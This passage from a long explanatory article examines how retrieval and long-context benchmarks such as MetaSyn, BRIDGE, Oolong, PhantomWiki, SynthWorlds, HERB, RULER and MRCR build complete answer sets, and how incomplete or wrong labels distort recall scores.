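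We can't apply RECOR's percentages to BrowseComp-Plus, where a page has to support one of several clues and the final answer is deliberately hard to find. But the results are a good reason to have someone read mined distractors before counting them as wrong, especially since relevant pages mislabeled as distractors lower the scores of the better search tools the most.

### Lists of studies that experts selected

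A published meta-analysis looks like a better source of labels, because experts have already searched the literature and decided which studies to include. A meta-analysis combines the results of earlier studies that address the same question and meet eligibility criteria set in advance. For example, reviewers might ask whether people who continue antidepressants after recovering from depression are less likely to relapse. They may exclude a trial on the same subject because it has the wrong comparison group or follow-up period.

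*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 422 reviews in the Nature family of journals. About 50 annotators screened 34,375 articles and kept those whose complete list of included studies they could read. The researchers matched the listed titles to records in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and combined the matching articles with related search results and some random articles to make a collection of 140,585 articles. An agent gets the research question and a structured description of the population, intervention or exposure, comparison and outcome, and has to find the articles that the reviewers included.

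The matching step lost many of the studies. The reviews report 38.4 included studies or articles on average, but the gold sets contain only 17.5. For the 86 reviews used for testing, the averages are 29.3 and 19.5. Unmatched articles that are not in the collection don't affect recall, since no agent can find them there. But if an article is in the collection under a slightly different title, the gold set is missing a correct answer. Xie and colleagues have kept the full lists of titles so that others can improve the matching.

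A review's list of included studies may also omit eligible ones, a problem that better matching would not solve. The reviewers may have overlooked a study, as the lawyers in Blair and Maron's experiment overlooked most of the relevant documents, or it may have appeared after they finished searching. The collection contains articles gathered for hundreds of other reviews, so it could easily include some of these missing studies, and an agent that correctly applies the eligibility criteria would lose marks for returning them. The makers could at least remove the later articles, because they recorded the end date of the search for 99.5% of the reviews.

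Xie and colleagues define the task as finding what the source review selected. By that definition, the gold set is complete except for the failed matches. But the agent sees the criteria, not the selection, so part of its score depends on whether it makes the same borderline decisions as one group of reviewers.

### Can language models fill the holes?

Language models can read far more than human assessors, so they could supply the labels missing from existing collections. Several projects have already relied on model judgments, including D-MERIT (2024), which tried to label all the evidence for each query. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that these earlier projects depend too much on a single model and proposes a debate between two models.

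The DREAM method gives a question, its known answers and a passage to two copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One copy starts from the position that the passage is relevant, the other that it is not. Each quotes evidence, responds to the other's argument and gives a verdict. If they agree after one or two rounds, their verdict becomes the label. If they still disagree, three crowdworkers read the debate and vote.

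Ban and colleagues used DREAM on 3,657 questions from seven existing collections. They took the top ten passages from each of 25 search systems, which gave 296,053 question-passage pairs. Three language models first discarded the pairs that all three considered irrelevant, leaving 116,622. DREAM labelled these, with the human work costing about $506. The revised benchmark, BRIDGE, adds 29,824 relevant passages to the 6,976 that the original makers had labelled.

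On average, 17.1% of a system's top ten results were relevant passages without a label. The average was 36.2% on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages with real queries from the Bing search engine, and 7.9% on questions about recreation such as games and films. The share ranged from 6.5% for the least affected system to 22.3% for the most affected, which uses a language model to expand the query. After the relabelling, 20 of the 25 systems changed rank. Most of these collections were built to test whether a system can find an answer, not every passage that contains it, so it isn't surprising that they had only about two labels per question. But when people reuse such labels to measure recall, they miss relevant passages and can rank systems wrongly.

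The case for relabelling depends on how accurate the new labels are. Ban and colleagues had seven graduate-level specialists label 700 pairs and compared several judges' labels with theirs.

| Judge | Relevant passages labelled correctly | Irrelevant passages labelled correctly | Cases that went to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language model | 97.5% | 50.2% | None |
| DREAM | 98.4% | 91.9% | 3.5% |
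| Crowdworkers | 97.8% | 89.9% | All |

All three rarely miss a relevant passage, so the models are good at finding missing answers among the passages they read. They differ in how many irrelevant passages they label relevant. The specialists judged 212 passages relevant and 488 irrelevant. At the rates in the table, the single model would label about 207 of the relevant passages correctly and 243 of the irrelevant ones wrongly, so more than half of its "relevant" labels would be false. DREAM would produce about 209 correct labels and 40 false ones, or 16% false. The single model had to answer true or false without giving an explanation, and one allowed to reason might do better.

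The proportion of false labels is probably higher in BRIDGE as a whole, because relevant passages seem to be rarer there than in the test sample. If DREAM's error rates hold for all 116,622 pairs, about 7,600 of the 29,824 new labels (a quarter) are false. An agent that returned every truly relevant passage in the gold set and nothing else would then get a recall of about 79%.

That is still better than a gold set missing four fifths of its known entries. It also makes the errors easier to find, since reviewers catch wrong entries much more often than omissions. At 30 seconds each, people could check all 29,824 new labels in about 250 hours.

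However, relabelling cannot recover passages that no judge reads. BRIDGE covers an average of 81 passages per question, and for MS MARCO only 65 out of 8.8 million. Ban and colleagues show that each additional search system contributes fewer new relevant passages, eventually almost none, and they conclude that the bias is effectively resolved. This is reasonable evidence about systems like the ones they used. But 13 of the 25 systems are versions of two search methods, with reordered results or rewritten queries, so they are likely to miss many of the same passages. And no system contributed anything below its tenth result, although MS MARCO questions have an average of 16.8 relevant passages after relabelling.

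DREAM also judges whether a passage supports an answer already on the list. It can find a second page that names a known answer, but it counts passages that support an unlisted answer as irrelevant. For someone who wants every novel set in Iceland, missing a novel is more serious than missing another page about a known one.

### Membership rules that allow a complete gold set

The gold set for a closed collection is most certain to be complete when a program can check every document against the membership rule. A program can check rules about a publication year, a recorded citation or an exact phrase in the text, and it can do this as reliably for a hundred thousand documents as for fifty.

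An answer set can also be complete when it is defined by a recorded decision, such as which pages editors filed under a category or which studies a review included. The question then has to be about that decision, and the agent needs a way to find out what was decided. Otherwise the test partly measures how well the agent guesses what the editors or reviewers did.

When the rule depends on what a document means, judging every document is practical for a collection of a few hundred, and a language model could do most of the reading. If a judge as accurate as DREAM screened all 328 entities in the LOFT collection for each of the 100 questions, it would wrongly flag about 26 entities per question and miss fewer than 2% of the correct ones. People could check and remove all of these false positives in roughly 22 hours.

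The same plan breaks down on a collection the size of BrowseComp-Plus. A false-alarm rate of 8.1% would mean about 8,100 wrongly accepted documents per question. The actual number would be lower, because Ban and colleagues measured the rate on passages that search systems had already ranked highly, and most documents in a large collection are easier to reject. But even one false alarm per thousand documents would leave people 100 to check per question, or 83,000 for the whole benchmark, which would take almost 700 hours. Until someone does that work, the benchmark's makers can measure an agent's precision by judging the documents it returns, but not its recall.

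## Generated records and invented worlds

Benchmark makers can avoid most of this judging by generating the documents from a database, because they then only have to check that each document matches its record.

### From a database to a pile of emails

Suppose an agent has to read the expense claims of an invented company and list every claim for more than $100 that has no receipt. The makers first define a schema, the set of fields that each record has: a claim number, an employee, a date, a type of expense, an amount, and whether there is a receipt. A program then fills in 300 records with random values, within limits that keep them plausible, so that nobody claims $3 for a flight. Next, the makers write the question as a database query:

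SELECT claim_number FROM claims WHERE amount > 100 AND receipt = 'no'

The query tests all 300 records and returns 24 claim numbers, which become the gold set. A program or a language model then turns each record into text, such as an email from the employee to the accounts department. Finally, the makers check the emails against the records.

If the query means the same as the question, the gold set is complete for the database, but an email can still omit the fact that puts its claim there. Claim 118 is a $140 taxi ride without a receipt, but its email might give the price and not mention the missing receipt. The claim would still be in the gold set, but no reader could tell that it belongs there. If each record has a 1% chance of losing its deciding fact, the probability that all 24 keep it is 0.99²⁴, or 0.79, so about one test in five would contain at least one answer that no agent can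 find. To be 99% sure that all 24 keep it, the makers would need a loss rate of about one in 2,400.

A generated email can also make one of the 276 claims that don't meet the rule appear to meet it. Claim 52 is a $180 dinner with a receipt, but a language model might embellish the email by adding that the employee has since lost the receipt. The claim would then appear to meet the rule but wouldn't be in the gold set. Because most records don't match, a much lower error rate has a similar effect here. If one in a thousand of these records matches by accident, the chance that none of the 276 does is 0.999²⁷⁶, or 0.76.

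Templates avoid most of these errors. *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs* (Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani, 2024) uses them to build HoloBench, which turns five existing databases on subjects such as wine, flights and football into reading tasks. Its templates state the columns each answer depends on and leave out details that could conflict with the answer. A row about an airport becomes a sentence with its name, city, country and elevation. Each input has room for only some of the rows, so HoloBench runs the query on those rows alone. If it ran the query on the whole database, the gold set would include rows missing from the input.

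HoloBench also lets researchers vary the length of the input and the amount of relevant text separately. GPT-4o scored 62.5% on inputs of 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), half of them relevant. At 64,000 tokens, it scored 52.0% when the relevant text stayed at 2,000 tokens and 37.5% when half of the input was relevant. Having more facts to combine lowered its score more than having more text to read. The score resembles recall because it is the share of the correct rows that appear in the answer, so adding wrong rows does not lower it.

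### Oolong's labelled texts

Benchmark makers can also use short texts that already have labels instead of writing new ones. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) does this in Oolong-synth, one of its two halves, which draws on ten public datasets, including text messages marked as spam or not spam, news stories sorted by topic, and film reviews marked positive or negative. A program picks a random mix of labels, selects texts to fit it, and gives each text a user ID and a date. The input includes everything except the labels. Input lengths range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, each double the last, with 400 test questions at each length.

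Some questions ask how many texts have a certain label, or which of two labels is more common. Others ask which user has the most texts with a label, or whether a label became more common after a certain date. The makers compute the answers from the hidden labels, the user IDs and the dates.

The model does not have to list the texts it counted, which makes Oolong an imperfect test of exhaustive search. For questions with a numerical answer, the score is

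score = 0.75^|y − ŷ|

where y is the correct number and ŷ is the model's. Suppose an input contains 200 spam messages. A model that finds 198 of them and nothing else has a recall of 99%, but its count is off by two and scores 0.56. A model that misses ten and wrongly includes ten others gets full marks.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) tests agents on a variant called OOLONG-Pairs, which requires a complete list of matching pairs instead. Lists of pairs magnify small errors. If 30 users meet a condition, they form 435 pairs, and an agent that overlooks one user misses 29 of them.

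### How far the labels can be trusted

Oolong-synth's gold answers depend on the labels in its source datasets, and some of those labels are wrong. The app review labels are based on the reviewers' own star ratings, and in one review labeled positive, the reviewer complains that the app keeps closing and asks for a fix. A headline about the footballer Wayne Rooney is labeled "World" instead of "Sports".

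Bertsch and colleagues removed both of these with a filter: two fairly weak models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, labelled every text, and those that both got wrong were dropped. This removed between 0% and 0.635% of the examples, depending on the dataset. A wrong label stays in if either model makes the same mistake. The filter can also remove texts whose labels are defensible, such as a question about where to buy caesium carbonate, filed under "Science & Mathematics". Such removals don't make the gold answers wrong, because the texts are also removed from the input.

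Even a few remaining label errors could matter in long inputs. A 256,000-token input made from text messages holds roughly 4,400 of them. If one label in a thousand is wrong, the answers of a model that classifies every message correctly will differ from about four labels. Some of these differences may cancel out, but if they all shift the count in the same direction, the model's count will be off by four and score 0.32.

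So far, wrong labels have probably had little effect on the results. Bertsch and colleagues reran the test on four models with the benchmark's label printed next to each text, so the models only had to find the relevant entries and count them. This raised scores by between 0.79 and 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer inputs. Because the models could use the printed label even when it was wrong, these gains are also an upper limit on the points they had been losing to wrong labels. But a model whose count is off by 50 scores close to zero whether or not four labels are wrong, so label errors will matter more as models get better at counting.

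### What the scores measure

On the longest inputs, many models failed to give an answer. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of the total. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of the total. It often replied that the task was impossible or impractical. Gemini 3 Pro returned no answer 45% of the time because it reached its output limit while reasoning. A low score can therefore mean that a model answered wrongly, declined to answer or reached its output limit, and readers can't tell which from the average alone.

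The other half, Oolong-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. The questions cover one to 24 episodes and ask, for example, how many dice rolls there were or which spells more than one character cast. The answers come from CritRoleStats, a fan project that recorded these events by hand, so they rely on careful searching and are not complete by construction. Several people checked the entries, but Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may remain.

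The transcripts also contain details that a database field leaves out. In one scene, a player rolls the dice, discovers that he has misunderstood a rule and takes the move back. The group lets him roll again, and the two rolls together count as one. A reader has to follow the conversation to know this, whereas each text in Oolong-synth can be understood on its own.

| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 tokens | Synthetic, 64,000 | Synthetic, 128,000 | Transcripts, one episode (55,000) | Transcripts, three episodes (175,000) |
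|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 71 | 62 | 65 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 61 | 46 | 59 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 37 | 25 | 60 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 50 | 48 | 51 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 35 | 23 | 46 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 48 | 21 |

At similar lengths, most models do about equally well on the two halves, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 do much worse on the synthetic half. Nearly every line of a synthetic input matters, and DeepSeek-R1 tends to label the lines one at a time until it runs out of tokens. In a sample of its reasoning, 56% of the attempts ended without an answer.

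A program could handle Oolong-synth by having a model label each text separately and then adding up the results. Bertsch and colleagues accept this, but argue that people do upload large files and ask about them in one go. Later work suggests that splitting up the task helps. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists GPT-5's scores on 199 questions with inputs of up to 4 million tokens: 59% with the whole document as input, 64% when it could call itself on parts of the document, and 72% as a coding agent. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes an agent that divides each task between program code and many small calls to a language model. Across four benchmarks, including one for long-context aggregation, it improved on the strongest rival set-up by an average of 24.8%.

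The transcripts are harder to divide. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and up to five steps, and it scored 16 points lower on single episodes than when it read the whole transcript. The agent was very simple, so a better one might close the gap.

Other recent scores for Oolong-synth are hard to compare. *TrajLong* (2026) reports 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, well above most of the figures in the table, but scores depend so heavily on input length that an average means little unless the length is known. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that leading models still score below the benchmark's ceiling, and that GPT-5.4's performance starts to drop at around 40,000 tokens when it reads the whole input. The best models available in December 2026 are newer than all of these and may well do better.

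### Worlds that no model remembers

To stop models from answering from memory, some makers invent the whole world that the records describe.

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates a new population for each test. A program builds family trees, links some people as friends, and gives everyone a name, a date of birth that fits the family tree, a job and a hobby. Templates turn these facts into a short article about each person. The number of possible worlds grows so quickly with the population that a model is very unlikely to have seen the same one. A world of 100,000 people takes about six minutes to generate on eight processor cores.

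Another program composes questions by nesting relationships, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" At the same time it writes the matching query in Prolog, a programming language for logic. Prolog holds all the facts about the world, along with rules such as this one:

nephew(X, Y) :- sibling(X, A), son(A, Y)

This means that Y is a nephew of X if X has a sibling A whose son is Y. Prolog tries every combination of people and returns all that satisfy the query, so the gold set is complete under these rules. But many people would also call their spouse's nephew their own, and a model that reads the question that way will lose precision, because the rule covers only the sons of siblings.

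The model has to list every answer, and its score is the F1 between its list and the gold set. With all the articles in its input and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o averaged 51% in a world of 50 people and 41% in a world of 500. The articles for a world of 5,000 people didn't fit in the input. A version that looked up articles as it went along stayed at 37 to 39% in all three worlds, while one that ran a single search before answering fell from 21% to 10%. A single search isn't enough to find the nephew of David's friend, because the system has to read David's article to learn who the friend is before it can look for the nephew. These models are now old, but the result still illustrates why exhaustive tasks need repeated searching.

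In *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), the makers keep the structure of the real world and change its names. They took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata and gave every person, place and organisation a new name of the right kind. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and when Toronto became Metrovale, the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They also shifted all the dates by the same amount. A language model wrote over 6,000 pages about this invented world, and then produced a second set with the real names restored. The two collections have the same sentences and links, so any difference in scores should come from what the model already knows. Gu and colleagues call the difference the knowledge advantage gap:

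KA = P_R − P_S

where P_R is performance with the real names and P_S is performance with the synthetic ones.

SynthWorlds tests whether inventing a world keeps models from answering from memory, using 1,200 questions that each require two to four facts from different pages. Each question has a single answer, so the benchmark doesn't measure recall over a full answer list. Without any documents, models had an F1 of about 20 points on questions with real names and close to zero on those with invented names.

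Searching the documents raised both scores without closing the gap. Compared with using no documents, a single search widened the gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed it by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively. The search tool, which itself relies on a language model, found fewer of the relevant pages in the invented world. Given the right pages along with some distractors, the models did at least as well on the invented names as on the real ones, so most of the difficulty was in finding the pages rather than understanding them.

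### A simulated software company

The Salesforce paper *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) simulates a software company with 530 employees and 30 products. Its benchmark, HERB, has 39,190 artifacts. Most are Slack messages, and the rest include documents, meeting transcripts, proposed code changes and customer profiles.

Experts first wrote 41 question templates, such as one for finding the employee IDs of the author and all reviewers of a product's requirements document. They then designed workflows that would produce the evidence needed to answer the questions. In one workflow, an employee drafts the document and shares it on Slack, a colleague comments, and two more people suggest changes in a meeting. Language models wrote the conversations, and the benchmark's makers linked each piece of evidence to the question it helps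 answer.

Each type of question has its own fixed procedure for finding the answer in this evidence, because the researchers did not trust a language model to do it. For the requirements document, the procedure picks out the comments that contain feedback, identifies the speakers and the author, and looks up their employee IDs. The workflow also produces distractors. For example, while colleagues review the requirements, another employee asks for comments on a separate design document.

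Choubey and colleagues describe the answers as guaranteed, but the guarantee depends on the links being complete. If a language model wrote a discussion of the design document in which someone commented on the requirements, the procedure would miss that reviewer. The guarantee also depends on what counts as feedback, since people could disagree about whether "looks good to me" makes someone a reviewer.

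The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, performed very differently depending on how much of the searching it had to do.

| What Gemini 2.5 Flash had to work with | Average score |
|---|---|
| A search tool for the whole company | 25 |
| A search tool for the right product's material | 42 |
| All of the product's material in its input | 77 |
| Only the linked evidence | 86 |

GPT-4o scored highest at searching the whole company, with an average of 33. It usually relied on its first results and rarely searched again. Without any documents, it scored zero on questions about people, customers and artifacts, even though it had generated the data.

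The bottom row can also help find faults in the answer key, because a model given all the evidence and nothing else should get nearly everything right. The researchers read 50 questions on which Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored zero with only the linked evidence. They attributed 32 to faulty reasoning, 16 to overlooked evidence and two to a failure to answer. They did the same for DeepSeek-R1 and again attributed every failure to the model. This is fairly good evidence that the key contains few gross errors. This check can't reveal reviewers in unlinked messages, because the models never saw those messages.

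HERB also includes 699 questions that the artifacts can't answer, such as a request for a competitor's demo links when nobody in the workflow discussed competitors. The search agents recognised between 6% and 64% of these as unanswerable, depending on the model. Such questions are especially sensitive to stray details, because one accidental mention of a competitor's demo would make that example answerable. *DRBench* (2025) also uses synthetic company files, but embeds chosen insights in them, which is closer to planting items.

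### Lost facts, added facts and inherited labels

The guarantee of a complete answer can fail in three main ways: the text omits a fact that is in the source data, the text adds one that isn't, or the source data is wrong.

Templates are the surest way to avoid losing facts. Gong and colleagues tried having Llama 3.3 70B write PhantomWiki's articles, found factual errors in them and went back to templates. But templated prose, such as "The job of David is a farmer", is easier to search than ordinary writing.

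Gu and colleagues let a language model write their pages. A second model then compared each page with its list of source facts and marked which ones were present, and they built questions only from those. Two researchers also checked 798 facts on 28 pages by hand and found 98.8% of them expressed and none contradicted. That is an excellent result for single-answer questions, because the makers can avoid asking about a missing fact. But if the 24 expense claims lost their deciding facts at the same rate, there would be only a 75% chance that all 24 kept them.

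When a check finds that an email is missing the fact that decides a claim, the makers can drop the claim from the gold set or rewrite the email. Rewriting is safer because the check may be wrong. Dropping a claim when the fact is in the email leaves the gold set incomplete, whereas an unnecessary rewrite does no harm as long as the makers check the new email too.

Accidental matches need a different check, because a list of intended facts doesn't show what else the writer added. SynthWorlds reduces the risk by writing the invented version first. A model writing about Austria may mention Vienna from memory, but it has no memorised facts to add about an invented country. A program also rejects pages that mention any person, place or organisation outside the source facts. This wouldn't catch an added detail that names none of these, such as a lost receipt.

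For the expense claims, the makers could have a model apply the membership rule to each of the 300 emails, without access to the records, and compare its selections with the query's. If only the query selects a claim, the email probably leaves out a fact from the record, and if only the model selects it, the email may match by accident. A model as accurate as the two-model debate that Ban and colleagues tested would wrongly flag about 22 of the 276 non-matching claims. A person could read those emails in 11 minutes, at 30 seconds each, and rewrite any that really did match.

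Checking a sample is not enough. Gu and colleagues checked 798 facts and found no errors, but they calculate that this result is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.4%. If non-matching claims turned into matches at that rate, the 276 emails would contain about one accidental match on average. Reading all 300 would take two and a half hours.

Wrong labels are mainly a problem when the text existed before the record, as in Oolong-synth. Bertsch and colleagues' filter catches some wrong labels, and their run with the labels supplied shows how much labelling affects the scores. A person could also estimate how many wrong labels remain by reading a random sample of the texts that passed the filter.

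Invented worlds largely avoid this problem, even if they start from flawed data. If Wikidata has the wrong birthplace for a scientist, the page about his invented counterpart and the gold answer will both repeat it. The answer is still correct, because the invented scientist has no birthplace other than the one in the database. In the version with real names, a model could be marked wrong for giving the true birthplace.

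## Items planted in long inputs

Planting items takes less work than generating a world, which requires producing every document in it. Researchers only insert a few sentences of their own into a long text and ask a model to find them. Because they know what they inserted and where, their list of planted items is complete before any model reads the text. They call a planted item a needle and the text around it the haystack.

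### One fact in a pile of essays

The method is named after *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023), a small program that inserts one fact into a long input, asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats this with different inputs. In the original version, the fact was about San Francisco and the surrounding text was essays by the investor Paul Graham.

The tester varies the length of the input in tokens and the depth of the fact, where 0% is the start of the text and 100% is the end. *LLM Context Length Testing*, the slides with Kamradt's results, shows GPT-4's accuracy at 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 15 depths. GPT-4 began to miss the fact in the longest inputs, when the fact was between 10% and 50% of the way through. Claude 2.1 was tested at 35 lengths and 35 depths, and its accuracy fell steadily as the inputs grew to 200,000 tokens.

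A researcher can move one planted sentence and leave everything else alone, so a consistent change in accuracy must come from the move. Natural documents don't allow this kind of control. But the same input can differ in length from model to model, because models split text into tokens differently. In *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025), one Tamil document came to 42,124 tokens for Gemini and 103,990 for Qwen.

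Models soon mastered the single-needle test, which can't show whether a model would find only some of several items. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported in April 2025 that GPT-4.1 found the needle at every position in inputs of up to a million tokens. According to Chroma, a company that makes search software, results like this created the impression that long inputs were largely a solved problem.

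### Planting several items

Kamradt's program can also plant several needles. The tester chooses the depth of the first, and the program spaces out the others:

interval = (100 − depth of the first needle) / number of needles

If the first of ten needles is placed 40% of the way into the input, the needles are spaced 6 percentage points apart, at 40%, 46%, 52% and so on up to 94%. In one example, the needles are three sentences that name figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as some of the most delicious pizza toppings.

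Liu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *World Model on Million-Length Video and Language with Blockwise RingAttention*, varied the number of needles planted and the number requested separately. Each needle assigns a random number to a city. In inputs of 128,000 tokens, their own model scored 98% when asked for one of four numbers, 83% for two of four and 83% for both of two, so its score depended on how many were requested. GPT-4 scored 80%, 82% and 92% on the same tasks, so the number planted seems to have mattered more for that model.

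*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) has 13 tasks, several of which use needles such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", where "long-context" is the key and 12345 is the value. In the multi-key task, the input contains needles with different keys and the model has to return the value for one key, so the other needles are distractors. The multi-query task requires the values for several keys. In the multi-value task, several needles share a key and the model has to return all their values.

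Another RULER task, variable tracking, hides a chain of statements in the input. One sets X1 to 12345, another sets X2 equal to X1, and a third sets X3 equal to X2. The model has to list every variable with the value 12345. Only the first statement mentions the number, so the model has to follow the chain to find the other variables.

In all these tests, the needles look different from the background unless the background also consists of needles. Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) removes that difference by using the same kind of text for both. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) traces the test to two papers from 2024, including Google's report on Gemini 1.5. In OpenAI's open version, the input is a long synthetic conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, such as a riddle about cars or a formal letter about erasers. Two, four or eight of the requests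 are identical. At the end, the model must reproduce the response to one of them, such as the sixth riddle about cars. Some of the background is very similar to the needles, such as a short story about tapirs when the question is about poems on tapirs.

In *Needle Threading*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2024) also make the needles and background alike, but both are meaningless. Their inputs consist only of key-value pairs, in which each key and value is a random 32-character identifier. In one task, the model gets a list of up to 25 keys and has to return their values. In another, they put a special character, such as an asterisk, into some of the keys, and the model has to return the value of every key that contains it.

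### Which tests ask for a complete set

Only some of these tests are exhaustive tasks.

| Test | What the model has to return | Complete set? |
|---|---|---|
| Kamradt, one needle | The planted fact | There is only one item |
| Liu and colleagues | The numbers for R named cities | No, even if R = N |
| RULER, multi-key | The value of one named key | No |
| RULER, multi-query | The values of several named keys | No |
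| RULER, multi-value | Every value of one key | Yes |
| RULER, variable tracking | Every variable with a certain value | Yes |
| Needle Threading, listed keys | The values of up to 25 named keys | No |
| Needle Threading, marked keys | The value of every key with a special character | Yes |
| MRCR | One piece of writing, identified by its position | No |

If the question names the keys, the model knows how many answers there are and can look them up one by one. Even when it has to return every planted item, it never has to decide whether something belongs on the list or whether to keep looking. Someone who asks for all the contracts that expire this year can't name them in the question, because they don't yet know which ones they are.

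MRCR falls in between. To return the sixth riddle about cars, a model has to recognise the five before it, so it needs most of the set even though it returns only one member. If it returns the seventh riddle instead, the answer doesn't show whether it missed an earlier one or miscounted.

### Finding most of them and finding all of them

If a model has a 95% chance of finding each needle, independently of the others, it finds all 8 needles 66% of the time (0.95⁸) and all 25 only 28% of the time (0.95²⁵). Its average recall is 95% in both cases. To find all 25 in 90% of inputs, it would need a 99.6% chance of finding each one.

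Real misses are unlikely to be independent. A model that retrieves poorly from the middle of an input may miss several needles there at once. If it finds every needle in 95% of inputs and none in the other 5%, its average recall is 95% and it returns a complete set 95% of the time. If the same number of misses is spread as thinly as possible, fewer sets are complete. With 8 needles there are 0.4 misses per input on average, so up to 40% of inputs could be missing one. With 25 needles there are 1.25, so every input could be missing at least one. An average recall of 95% is therefore compatible with a complete set in 60 to 95% of inputs for 8 needles, and in 0 to 95% for 25. Researchers need to report the share of complete answers as well as the average to show where in that range a model falls.

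RULER gives partial credit, so a model that returns three of four values scores 75%. On ONERULER, Kim and colleagues' multilingual version, the same answer scores zero. Someone comparing scores across the two could easily mistake the stricter marking for a weaker model.

The tests also differ in how they treat wrong answers. RULER checks only whether the correct values appear somewhere in the output, so a model that listed every number in the input would get full marks. Roberts and colleagues mark only as many answers as there are correct values, starting from the first. This stops a model from gaining by listing everything, but if there are 25 correct values, a model that gives all of them followed by ten wrong ones still gets a perfect score.

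OpenAI's MRCR uses a program to score how similar an answer is to the correct text, rather than counting items. An answer scores zero if it doesn't begin with the random string of characters specified in the question. A model that returns the wrong riddle about cars can still get partial credit, because two riddles about cars share words and letters. An MRCR score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the model picked the right text 60% of the time.

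### Results from 2024 and 2025

Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on RULER. A model passed at a given length if it scored above 85.6%, the score of a small older model, Llama 2 7B, on inputs of 4,000 tokens. Developers claimed that all 17 could handle at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed at that length. GPT-4's average over the 13 tasks fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 128,000, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell only from 96.7% to 94.4%.

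RULER tested one open model, Yi-34B, more closely. Its score fell by about 15 points when the number of queries rose from one to eight. Since RULER gives partial credit, asking for more items shouldn't lower the score if each one stays as easy to find. The drop suggests that the requests interfered with one another. When several values shared a key, Yi-34B often repeated some of them and left out others. Distractors lowered its score even more, by about 40 points on 256,000-token inputs that consisted entirely of needles with other keys.

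In Needle Threading, the number of keys to look up, from one to 25, made little difference to the stronger of the 17 models. Input length mattered much more. Several models scored below 20% as the inputs approached their limits, although GPT-4o was almost perfect throughout. Scores were lower on the exhaustive version of the task, where models had to find the marked keys themselves, even though it used the same kind of input and the same numbers of items. Scores on this version also fell as the number of marked keys rose, if the keys were scattered through the input rather than next to one another.

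ONERULER has tasks in 26 languages. Unlike earlier tests, it tells the model to answer "none" if the text doesn't contain the requested number. Kim and colleagues found that adding this instruction lowered accuracy by 32% at 128,000 tokens, even when the number was present. Many models, particularly OpenAI's o3-mini-high, wrongly answered "none". Earlier needle tests had made the task easier by implying that the text contained an answer.

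Some of ONERULER's questions have no answer. The gold set is then empty and recall is undefined because its formula divides by zero, so a separate rule has to count "none" as correct. When four values shared a key, models often missed at least one. Kim and colleagues left out refusals and cases where a reasoning model ran out of tokens before answering, so the published accuracies somewhat overstate the performance of models that often did either.

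MRCR was much harder than the single-needle test in 2025. With two identical requests, GPT-4.1 scored 57.2% at 128,000 tokens and 46.3% at a million, and o1, an early reasoning model, scored 22.1% at 128,000. Mai and Attia tested ten or so models on 100 examples of OpenAI's MRCR. The best scored 25.6%, and GPT-4.1 scored 21.4%, far below what OpenAI had reported. They measured input length in words rather than tokens, which allows longer inputs, and may have included examples with more identical requests. They also warn that developers had used several versions of both MRCR and the single-needle test, including one internal to Google.

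### Scores from 2026

Models improved quickly on MRCR in 2026. Google DeepMind tests its models on a second version with eight identical requests. The table shows the scores of three successive Flash models, from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Average up to 128,000 tokens | At 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May | 77.3% | 26.6% |
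| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July | 91.8% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August | 97.0% | – |

The middle column is Google DeepMind's cumulative score over a range of input lengths, while the last column covers only million-token inputs. Some of the gap between the two columns therefore comes from the shorter inputs in the middle column's average.

Models from other laboratories have also done well on very long inputs. CodingFleet, a vendor of AI coding tools, lists GPT-5.5 at 74.0% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, about twice GPT-5.4's 36.6%. It reports 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens but only 32.2% for its successor, Opus 4.7, so newer models aren't always better at this.

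Eight-needle MRCR has eight items planted in the input, but the model returns only one of them. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds about tasks that require returning every item. If a model had a 97% chance of returning each of the eight correctly, and the chances were independent, it would return all eight 78% of the time. If each chance were 54%, it would return all eight less than 1% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, because an MRCR score isn't a probability.

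### Planting ideas instead of sentences

A planted magic number appears in the text exactly as it should appear in the answer. Benchmark makers can also plant ideas, which can be worded in many ways and are usually what people want from the reports and emails they read for work.

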